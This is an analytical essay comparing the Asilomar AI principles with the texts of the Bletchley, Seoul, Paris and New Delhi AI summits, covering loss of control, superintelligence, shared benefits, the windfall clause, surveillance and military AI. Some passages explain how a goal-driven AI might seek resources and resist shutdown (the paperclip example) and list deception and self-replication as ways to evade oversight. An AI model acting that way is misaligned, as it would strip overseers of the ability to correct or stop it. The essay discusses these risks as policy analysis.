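Most of these changes are small, and one, if anything, slightly strengthens the warning. The draft warned of "significant, even catastrophic" harm and the final text of "serious, even catastrophic" harm. The word "existential" is not in any of the passages Bloomberg quoted, so there is no evidence that anyone removed it.

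The change to the passage on control matters most because the draft described a mechanism. An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and hasn't been switched off. A system that plans well may therefore try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever goal people gave it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, which takes resources from everything else and then resists the people who want to stop it. Brookings quotes Yoshua Bengio making the same argument about "subgoals" such as controlling the environment and surviving.

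The draft's warning doesn't depend on whether AI has desires, though a sceptic could object that machines don't "seek" anything. The Brookings essay describes even superintelligent AI as a tool without purposes of its own, but it also explains how a badly chosen task could lead such a tool to fight for survival. "Unintended issues of control", by contrast, could describe a car with bad brakes, and the phrase gives a reader no reason to expect that a more capable system might be harder to correct.

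No public record shows who asked for the softer wording. Milligan and Deutsch attribute requests to only one participant, the European Commission. It asked for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and an approach consistent with the EU's AI legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither request obviously explains cutting a sentence about AI systems reducing human control.

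There is little evidence that China objected to discussing human control of AI, though it is an easy suspect. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a report from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, covers the Bletchley speech by Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, and its headline hardly suggests such an objection. Wu also insisted that every country has an "equal right to develop and use AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets this as an implicit warning against restrictive rules, but a country could hold that view and still accept a frank description of the danger.

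### Whether the softer wording was worth it

Even if nobody knows who wanted which change, every delegation had to accept the final text. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the declaration and thought this was unsurprising for a first compromise between rivals with different legal systems. Sunak's team had believed from the start that a text without China would mean much less. On that view, China's agreement was worth accepting vaguer wording.

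Some later events support this. Wu joined the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reports that China's leaders now repeatedly praise Bletchley's role, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi have called for safety measures to prevent a loss of human control. Concern about catastrophic risk was also growing among Chinese AI researchers, so Bletchley wasn't the only influence, but it would have been less likely to have any influence if it had excluded China.

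People who worried about extinction were also fairly pleased. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the text stops short of mentioning AI takeover or human extinction, and grades the wording "maybe B+". It rates the number and importance of the signatory countries more highly than the wording.

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* is much harsher, calling the outcome "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". The Seoul statement is better evidence that Bletchley's wording had a drawback. In it, six months after Bletchley, ministers named manipulation, deception and self-replication as ways a model could evade human oversight. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 25 endorsed the Seoul statement. Most of them were therefore willing to accept explicit language about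 AI escaping control, at least by May 2024, and the vaguer text may have gained only a few signatures.

However, China was among the countries that did not sign, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues* takes that absence as a sign that the consensus had limits. The paper doesn't establish that the passage on control was the reason. The six months between the summits may also have made ministers more willing to be specific.

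Stronger wording about machines increasing their own influence would also have had critics. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London quoted in City A.M.'s *AI*, was encouraged that the declaration included China but worried by its emphasis on frontier models. She thought it neglected powerful systems from the previous ten years that were already doing harm.

The compromise seems worthwhile if it was necessary, because the ministers restored most of the lost meaning within six months and China's participation was hard to get in any other way. But it remains unproven that China or anyone else would have refused to sign the October draft.

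### Capability caution and superintelligence

Loss of control came up again at Seoul, but no summit text mentions superintelligence. Under Asilomar principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit everyone "rather than one state or organization". The Bletchley definition of frontier AI is broad enough to include a superintelligent system, so the declaration's statements about testing and responsibility would apply to one. But the summit texts have no equivalent to principle 23's requirement about whom superintelligence should serve, apart from general references to AI for "the good of all".

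Governments also said little about how capable AI might become, the subject of principle 19. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) explains the principle as a safety measure, since planning as if there were no upper limit is safer until someone finds one. Although the principle has "caution" in its title, some participants supported it for nearly the opposite reason. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what AI could do in helping people think.

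A July 2025 Brookings essay is a good example of what principle 19 warns against. It welcomed governments' shift away from existential risk at the Paris summit, partly because dangerous AI still seemed remote. Brookings argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's codebase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and METR's study suggests that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Brookings also argued that limited money should go to present harms first. That argument still holds, but it was much easier to accept when the larger danger seemed decades away.

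### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

While governments avoided the subject, the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Asilomar principles, changed its position. It launched a new open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably.

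Principle 23 permits superintelligence if it is built for the right purpose, while the Statement prohibits it until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. These conditions are different in kind, so a developer could meet one without meeting the other. If a company built a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe and voters supported, but ran it entirely for the benefit of one country, it would satisfy the Statement but violate principle 23. A laboratory that sincerely wanted to help all humanity but couldn't show that its system was safe might satisfy principle 23, but it would violate the Statement.

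The new conditions are easier to check than the old one, though still not easy. A poll can measure public support and a survey can show whether scientists agree, but anyone can claim to serve humanity. The Statement doesn't specify how large either majority must be or who would enforce the prohibition. Stuart Russell, who signed it, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the intention, but it doesn't fit the word "prohibition".

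The Statement's supporters are a much broader group than Asilomar's. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, names Bengio and Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Statement has more than 71,000 signatures, and one of the institute's pages puts the number above 106,000.

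Hardin doesn't name the head of any leading AI company among the supporters, though Hassabis and Musk both signed the Asilomar principles. Principle 23's sentence about the benefit of all humanity requires very little of a company, while a prohibition would stop work that several companies have stated as their goal.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result, because people can dislike unregulated development without opposing a race, and others may have had no opinion. The 64% figure is more relevant, though it comes from an organisation campaigning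 for that answer.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, heads of AI companies argued publicly over the question in principle 16. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a superintelligent AI. Axios had reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions, according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

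Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

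Amodei opposes letting AI govern people, but distinguishes this from letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He argues that giving AI more freedom in such tasks is often clearly desirable and will save many lives. He would still consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs, or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

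The distinction works well for cars and cancer drugs. It is harder to apply to a health service that lets AI design treatments, rank them by cost and decide which patients get them. Each step looks like a task, but by the last one the AI is making decisions that voters would normally expect a minister to answer for. The same problem arises when AI writes software and that software is the next AI model.

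All three executives could endorse principle 16 without changing their positions, because it lets people delegate as much as they choose and doesn't require that the choice be reversible. The governments' phrase "human oversight" is vaguer but more useful here, since it at least requires that someone be able to step in after the AI has taken over the work.

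## Shared benefit and shared prosperity

Even if people keep full control of AI, only a few of them might benefit from it. Two principles in the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list address this problem. Under principle 14, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and under principle 15, the prosperity it creates should "be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Both apply to every kind of AI, while principle 23 sets a similar requirement for superintelligence alone. Neither principle 14 nor 15 assigns responsibility to anyone, and nobody checks whether they are followed.

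A company can satisfy one of these principles without the other. If it gives away a medical chatbot that a billion people use but keeps all the advertising revenue, it does well on principle 14 and badly on principle 15. A company that sold AI only to hedge funds but gave its profits to the public would do well on principle 15 and badly on principle 14.

Prosperity can also spread widely while the gap between rich and poor grows. If AI raised everyone's income by 10%, a person on $1,000 a year would gain $100 and a person on $1 million would gain $100,000. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, later asked for AI to decrease inequality as well as improve people's economic condition. It made this request in a submission on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024.

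### The reasons given in 2017

Yoshua Bengio gave a moral argument and a safety argument for principle 15 in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017). He thinks dignity and justice require a society to redistribute wealth. He also said that people are more likely to misuse AI or use it irresponsibly where there is a lot of violence and inequality, so a more equal world would be safer.

The safety argument is plausible for crimes that stem from poverty or resentment, though Bengio offered no evidence for it in the interview. It is weaker for misuse by people who are already rich or powerful. If one person with a capable model could cause a catastrophe, halving the number of people who want to cause one would only roughly halve the risk.

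Other participants were thinking about jobs. In Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (2017), Dan Weld expects AI to put many people out of work and widen the income gap. Roman Yampolskiy assumes that all jobs will disappear, which would leave sharing as the only way for people to get what they need. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, agrees that inequality is a fundamental problem but thinks the same is true of most technologies.

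Tegmark discusses jobs and income at more length in *Life 3.0*. Following the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, he describes three ways digital technology increases inequality. It rewards the educated, shifts income from workers to the owners of companies, and lets a few superstars sell to the whole world at almost no extra cost. He doubts that new jobs will always replace the old ones, and imagines two horses in 1900 reassuring each other that the motor car will bring new work for horses. If machines did most of the work, governments could pay everyone a basic income, but people would also need another source of the purpose and company they now get from a job.

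Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, defended principle 14 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*. He pointed out that some person, company or nation will get the most powerful AI first, and he took the principle to mean that, whoever wins, "It's not yours." Settling this in advance strengthens the argument, because people who don't yet know who will win all have a reason to agree to share. But Greene reads more into the principle than its wording supports, since the owner of a technology can share its benefits and still own it.

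Patrick Lin objected to the phrase "as many people as possible" in principle 14. He argued that a rule that counts only how many people gain can justify severe harm to a few. Principle 11, on dignity and rights, would exclude the worst cases, so his objection applies more to principle 14 by itself than to the whole list.

Guruduth Banavar of IBM proposed a small change to the wording of principle 15 that would have removed most of its substance. He wanted prosperity to be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population". Under that wording, a society could share prosperity by giving people a chance to earn it, without redistributing any money. Governments have since taken much the same view, though there is no sign that they got it from him.

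### Access and skills instead of income

Governments kept principle 14 and added a good deal to it. The Bletchley Declaration connects AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030 in areas such as poverty, health and education. It also mentions the digital divide between people who have good access to computers and the internet and people who don't, and welcomes policies that could help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

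In Seoul, ministers recognised that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably". They promised to support AI education and to work with developing countries on research and training, and they welcomed efforts to retrain workers. In the Australian government's copy, the leaders' annex on safety science uses almost the same phrase, describing equitable sharing "around the globe" as the eventual purpose of the research.

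None of the summit texts specifies how anyone should share profits. The ministers described AI as a tool for strengthening "social safety nets", but did not suggest that AI companies should help to pay for them.

Concentrating on access and skills is reasonable, because a country with its own engineers and computers can keep earning from AI for decades, while payments from abroad can stop whenever the payer chooses. But access does not guarantee income. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi uses an American AI model to read X-rays, and a bank in the same city uses another to replace its call centre. Patients get faster diagnoses and the bank's customers get quicker answers, which largely satisfies principle 14, but the subscription fees go to the United States and the call centre's workers lose their wages.

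### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) offers the most detailed plan for putting principle 15 into practice. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. The 2020 report's illustrative version works like an income tax with four brackets, based on a company's annual profit as a share of world output. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

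| Share of world output | Profit in dollars | Portion of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned $65.3 billion after tax in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or about 0.22% of world output. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $141 billion. That comes to $1.4 billion for the year, which is about 0.5% of its profit, or 18 cents for each person on Earth. The company returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that one quarter,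 twenty times what it would owe for the year.

The clause counts profit before income tax, so the real amount would be higher by $10 million for every extra billion dollars of profit. A chipmaker might also argue that the clause is meant for companies that build or use advanced AI, not for their suppliers.

The payments become large only in the third bracket. A company with a profit of 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $1.2 trillion, a total of $251 billion. That is about a tenth of its profit, or $31 for each person in the world. Nvidia would need to earn more than four times as much as it does now to enter this bracket.

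That is much less remote than it was. O'Keefe and colleagues note that in 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and that Apple, the most profitable technology company, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output. They found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket.

Their case for signing relies heavily on a windfall being unlikely. A company gives up little, on average, by promising part of a fortune it will probably never make, and in return it may gain goodwill and recruit more easily. The low odds also help legally, because American courts judge a company's gift by what directors could expect when they agreed to it. A shorter paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), compares the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and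 later brought him more than $5 billion. This argument gets weaker as AI profits grow, because directors can no longer treat a windfall as a remote possibility, so the best time to sign was probably around when the report came out.

Many people would prefer governments to tax the profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. Their clause could reduce what a company owes under it if the company's taxes were already high. But they argue that a government spends taxes mostly on its own citizens. Kenya, which signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, can't tax most of what an American company earns, so a promise by the company may be the only way for Kenyans to get a share. Kenya's need may also be greater. Poorer countries have often developed by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, and the report warns that automation could close that route.

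The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree, and asks whether society could prevent that inequality instead. The Nvidia figures support the objection, since a company can earn $261 billion a year and owe almost nothing under the clause. Lower brackets would partly fix this, but fewer companies would sign.

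*Life 3.0* and the governments treat sharing mainly as a question of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) connects it to safety in a different way from Bengio, by modelling rival companies. If the winner has to give part of the prize to causes that the losers also care about, losing matters less and companies have less reason to cut corners. The effect could be large in Armstrong and colleagues' model of two teams. When team A leads by 0.2, its best level of safety is 0.2 divided by the enmity between the teams. If the clause cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, A could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

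How much enmity between companies would fall depends on how much they expect to give away and whether they like the same causes. A promise to donate half of one percent would hardly reduce it.

### Paris, February 2025

Sharing benefits became a much larger part of the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the signatures of 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories stressed the "urgency to narrow the inequalities" and put access to AI first among their priorities.

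They also wanted to avoid "market concentration", which is closer to principle 15 than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. A company with few competitors can charge more and keep more profit, so competition passes some of the gains to customers. But the phrase is part of a sentence about helping innovation thrive, and the signatories promised no specific measures against dominant companies.

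The summit's priorities are clearer than its funding. Founding members launched a platform for "public interest AI" to provide technical help and support work on data, models, computing power and training, but the statement doesn't give a budget for it. Countries also agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. According to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), 91 partners, including ten countries and 37 technology companies, joined a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact. The large sum announced around the summit was for France itself, where President Emmanuel Macron presented a plan for €109 billion of French and foreign investment in AI, according to *AI Summit*, an article by the cloud computing company Cloud Temple.

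The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on the harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave a member of the House of Lords the same explanation five months later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with.

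The American government gave no formal reason. The Law Gazette looks for one in Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", and concludes that the two countries apparently refused for opposite reasons. Vance's complaint doesn't fit the statement very well, because the statement contains no rules. DW reports that he also warned against relying on technology from authoritarian states, but the United States was willing to sign a text alongside China a year later. None of these explanations has much to do with sharing the benefits of AI.

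### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit, in New Delhi, produced the longest list of supporters so far. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Three African countries signed at Bletchley, seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi.

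The declaration opens with the belief that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Most of the rest describes projects, including a charter on access to basic AI resources, a collection of successful AI applications for countries to copy, and a set of principles for retraining workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in only a few pages. Governments mostly "take note" of the projects, a diplomatic phrase that doesn't commit them to joining or paying for anything.

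Money came mainly from investors. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week big on investment but thinner on binding commitments, and its headline puts the resulting boost at $200 billion. New data centres may well help India, but investors expect a return, so this is different from sharing profits. AI companies also made some voluntary commitments, including one to provide evidence on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such evidence would be useful to a government that wanted to help displaced workers, but the government would still have to fund that help.

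Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with its refusal in Paris. The Paris statement has a paragraph on trust and safety that praises the work of Bletchley and Seoul. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures by industry, but they didn't mention national security, and they said no more than in Paris about how to govern AI globally. The New Delhi text therefore did little to address Britain's objections to the Paris statement. Either the British government had changed its standard or its stated reason for refusing to sign in Paris was incomplete.

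### Whether benefits displaced risks

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits around the world. A word count that includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but excludes titles and lists of signatories, confirms half of this claim.

| Text | "Risk" | "Benefit" |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 18 | 2 |
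| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 | 8 |
| Paris statement | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 4 |

Risk clearly disappeared from the Paris and New Delhi texts. The count understates their attention to benefits, because governments wrote at length about access and skills without using the word "benefit". Even so, the Seoul text mentions both risk and benefits most often. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all supported that text, with its warnings about biological weapons and AI that escapes human control. Poorer countries were therefore willing to discuss severe risks in the same document as development, and it is hard to blame their priorities for the later disappearance of risk.

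A change of government in Washington is at least as good an explanation. The Biden administration signed in Seoul, while Vance told the Paris summit that he opposed excessive precaution. The first summit text his government signed does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The hosts mattered too, since both France and India wanted investment. No public drafting record exists to show which factor mattered most.

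Work on risk also continued elsewhere. A British minister looked forward to presenting the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in New Delhi, and a smaller group of countries and companies returned to safety in the Paris Call of November 2026. But a scientific report doesn't commit any government to act on it, so it doesn't fully make up for the shift away from safety.

Poorer countries had good reasons to insist on benefits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. In a speech published by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots." A country with no AI industry and no place in the negotiations might reasonably suspect that rules about frontier models exist partly to protect those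 who already have them.

Countries that want a share of AI's benefits can also care about safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) adopts the risk categories of that year's international safety report and sets out a five-step plan for research and policy in Africa. It argues that rules written without Africans may not deal with the dangers Africans face. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) likewise argues that Global Majority countries should get more than an invitation to sign agreements others have already drafted. There is also a practical argument, perhaps the strongest according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), that rules on AI have to be global to work because a dangerous developer can move to a country that has none.

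Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of safety pushes out everything else. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons connected to her race or sex. If the system doesn't explain its decisions, she can't prove the harm, and the developer can still call the product safe. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from the safety framing but, as their title shows, were not satisfied with the result. Deepak P. is right that a test for biological weapons won't find a biased hiring system, but that is a reason to test for both problems, and the Bletchley Declaration mentions both.

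Benefits and safeguards could support each other. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would promote AI research and access while also developing safeguards and monitoring compliance. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips, which would give poorer countries a good reason to accept the rules. The arrangement would also give the few countries that control the chip supply a lot of power over everyone else. No summit has attempted such an exchange, and the access that governments described in New Delhi does not depend on any safeguards.

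The risk also depends on what is shared. If a rich country gives a foreign laboratory enough computing power to train a frontier model, someone there could misuse it. Payments under a windfall clause would carry much less of that risk. The difference is negligible for most of what governments have in mind, such as computer literacy courses and better public services, but it would matter if they ever shared the most powerful systems.

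## Limits on governments: weapons, surveillance and political power

Five of the Asilomar principles would limit how states use AI: principle 8 on AI in court, 12 and 13 on personal data and liberty, 17 on the power that comes from controlling advanced AI, and 18 on autonomous weapons. All but principle 18 could also apply to companies. In the summit texts, governments endorsed privacy, human rights and the rule of law, but added no limits on their own use of AI.

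### Courts and personal data

Under principle 8, an autonomous system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". This is one of the more precise Asilomar principles because it covers a definite setting and requires that someone be able to check the explanation. In 2013, four years before the principles, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a computer program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The company that sold the program kept its formula secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in July 2016, though it told judges to treat such scores with caution. Principle 8 would have required an auditable explanation of the score if a risk score counts as the work of an "autonomous system", which is debatable.

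The Bletchley Declaration mentions justice only as one of the areas where people already use AI. The Seoul ministers praised AI's benefits for "administration, welfare, education and healthcare" but did not mention courts. They included explainability among their general principles for safety. A defendant's lawyer could quote that principle, but it wouldn't give the defendant a right to an explanation.

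Principle 12 gives people a right to access, manage and control the data they generate. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told the Future of Life Institute that AI can create a "persona" for someone, including personality traits and emotional make-up, and that he wanted to control how his own persona is created. The principle may not give him that control. If a phone company's records place a customer at a mosque every Friday, an AI could conclude that she is a Muslim. A hostile government would want to know this, but a right over the location data she generated doesn't clearly extend to what an AI concludes from it.

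Under Principle 13, as copied in LegiScan, a database of American bills, the use of AI on personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". "Real" covers cases in which the police act on messages that the writer thought were private. "Perceived" extends the principle to people who believe that the police read their messages, and who may stop criticising the government even if nobody is reading them. The word "unreasonably" weakens the principle, because any government that watches its citizens believes it has good reasons, and the principle provides no court or regulator to judge those reasons.

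The leaders at Seoul called for cooperation to protect "fundamental freedoms and privacy", and the ministers listed "effective data management and protection" among their safety principles. In the Australian government's copy, the ministers also mention personal data in their section on innovation, in a list with copyright and other intellectual property. The same section discusses the state's own use of AI but covers only the benefits.

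The best counterexample is paragraph 1.1 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which calls on "all relevant actors" to deal with AI's harmful effects. A police force that uses face recognition is arguably one of these actors, but the ministers only encourage it to act, and it would be assessing itself.

### Power over political life

Under principle 17, the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends. A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI could do enough of their work, their refusal would matter less. Weapons that need no soldier to fire them would add to this danger, so principles 17 and 18 are more closely related than they look.

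In 2021 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute testified that the principles on liberty and non-subversion tend to be set aside. He is not neutral about how much attention his institute's principles deserve, but the later summit texts support his claim. The leaders at Seoul presented the protection of democratic values as a use for AI and did not suggest that a government's own AI might threaten democracy.

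An innocent explanation for the neglect is that words like "subvert" and "unreasonably" are hard to turn into a rule that an official can follow. That excuses governments for not copying the principles word for word, but it is a weaker excuse for not naming any particular practice that a legislature can ban, such as face recognition at protests.

### Systems that are not on the market

All three Seoul texts limit some of their promises to AI that is already on the market or open to the public.

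| Text | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, paragraph 6 | "commercially and publicly available AI systems" | Environmentally sustainable technology and infrastructure |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, paragraph 2 | "commercially and publicly available AI systems" | The work of safety institutes and similar bodies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2 | "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models or systems" | The role of governments in setting up frameworks to manage risk |

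Read literally, the leaders' "and" is narrower than the ministers' "or". A fraud detector sold only to banks is commercially available but not publicly available, so only the ministers' wording would cover it. This difference is probably unintentional.

Both versions leave out a surveillance system that an intelligence agency builds for itself and a targeting system that an army develops in its own laboratories. They also leave out a model that a company has trained but uses only internally, as it would for automated AI research. It is less clear whether they cover a commercial model that an army buys. The phrase describes the product and not the customer, so the ordinary version is covered. A version that the developer adapts for secret military work and sells to nobody else might not be.

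The gap is smaller than it first appears. Paragraph 1.1 covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", and the paragraphs on chemical weapons and on AI that escapes human oversight have no such restriction. But the ministers put the phrase in paragraph 1.2, where governments accept a role in making rules. They probably wanted to keep defence and intelligence out of the discussion, although no public record confirms this.

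### The ultimatum of February 2026

In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that the company permit all lawful uses, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its products, or to compel it to comply under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act.

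Dario Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The same day, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

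The department argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool within the law. This is a serious argument, since few people would want an arms manufacturer to choose which wars its customers could fight. Principle 17 partly supports it, because companies that control advanced AI could also use that power to override civic processes.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. If Anthropic is right, a lawful use of AI can still be what principle 13 was meant to prevent. On weapons, the company argued mainly that its models weren't yet reliable enough to select targets without a person. This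 safety argument would lose its force if the models improved, but an arms race could then become more dangerous.

Max Tegmark supported the limits but wanted lawmakers to write them into law. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published on the day of the deadline, he argued that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He was right that the arrangement was weak, because a company can drop its conditions when it needs the money, and a customer can go to a rival that sets none.

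The United States had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and all three Seoul texts, but none of them would have settled this dispute. Claude is commercially available, so it falls within the ministers' phrase. But paragraph 1.2 is about governments managing the risks of a company's model, and does not address risks that come from what a government wants to do with the model.

### The pressure to build autonomous weapons

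Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." These weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Toby Walsh told the institute in 2017 that a race was already under way. He worried less about very clever machines than about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians and would be misused by despots, terrorists and hackers. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, did not want his own research to start wars or make them deadlier.

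Armies might build autonomous weapons even if they would prefer that neither side had them. Radio jamming is one reason. A remotely controlled drone is useless once the enemy cuts the link to its pilot, but a drone that can choose its own target can keep operating. If one side builds such drones, the other loses more battles until it does the same, so neither gains by holding back alone.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Hegseth's claim that drones account for most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Most drones still have human pilots. Activists cited in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) say that armies have in a few cases used drones that can strike independently, but not yet on a large scale.

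The summit texts mention none of these limits, and the only weapons they refer to are chemical and biological. States have discussed their own military AI elsewhere, with mixed results.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. On 1 November, while other delegates were at Bletchley Park, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that about 30 countries had joined it. By late 2024, 58 countries had joined, but China and Russia had not.

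In this declaration, governments make promises about their own conduct, which the AI summits avoided. They agree to review the legality of new weapons, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators, test the systems, and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the results.

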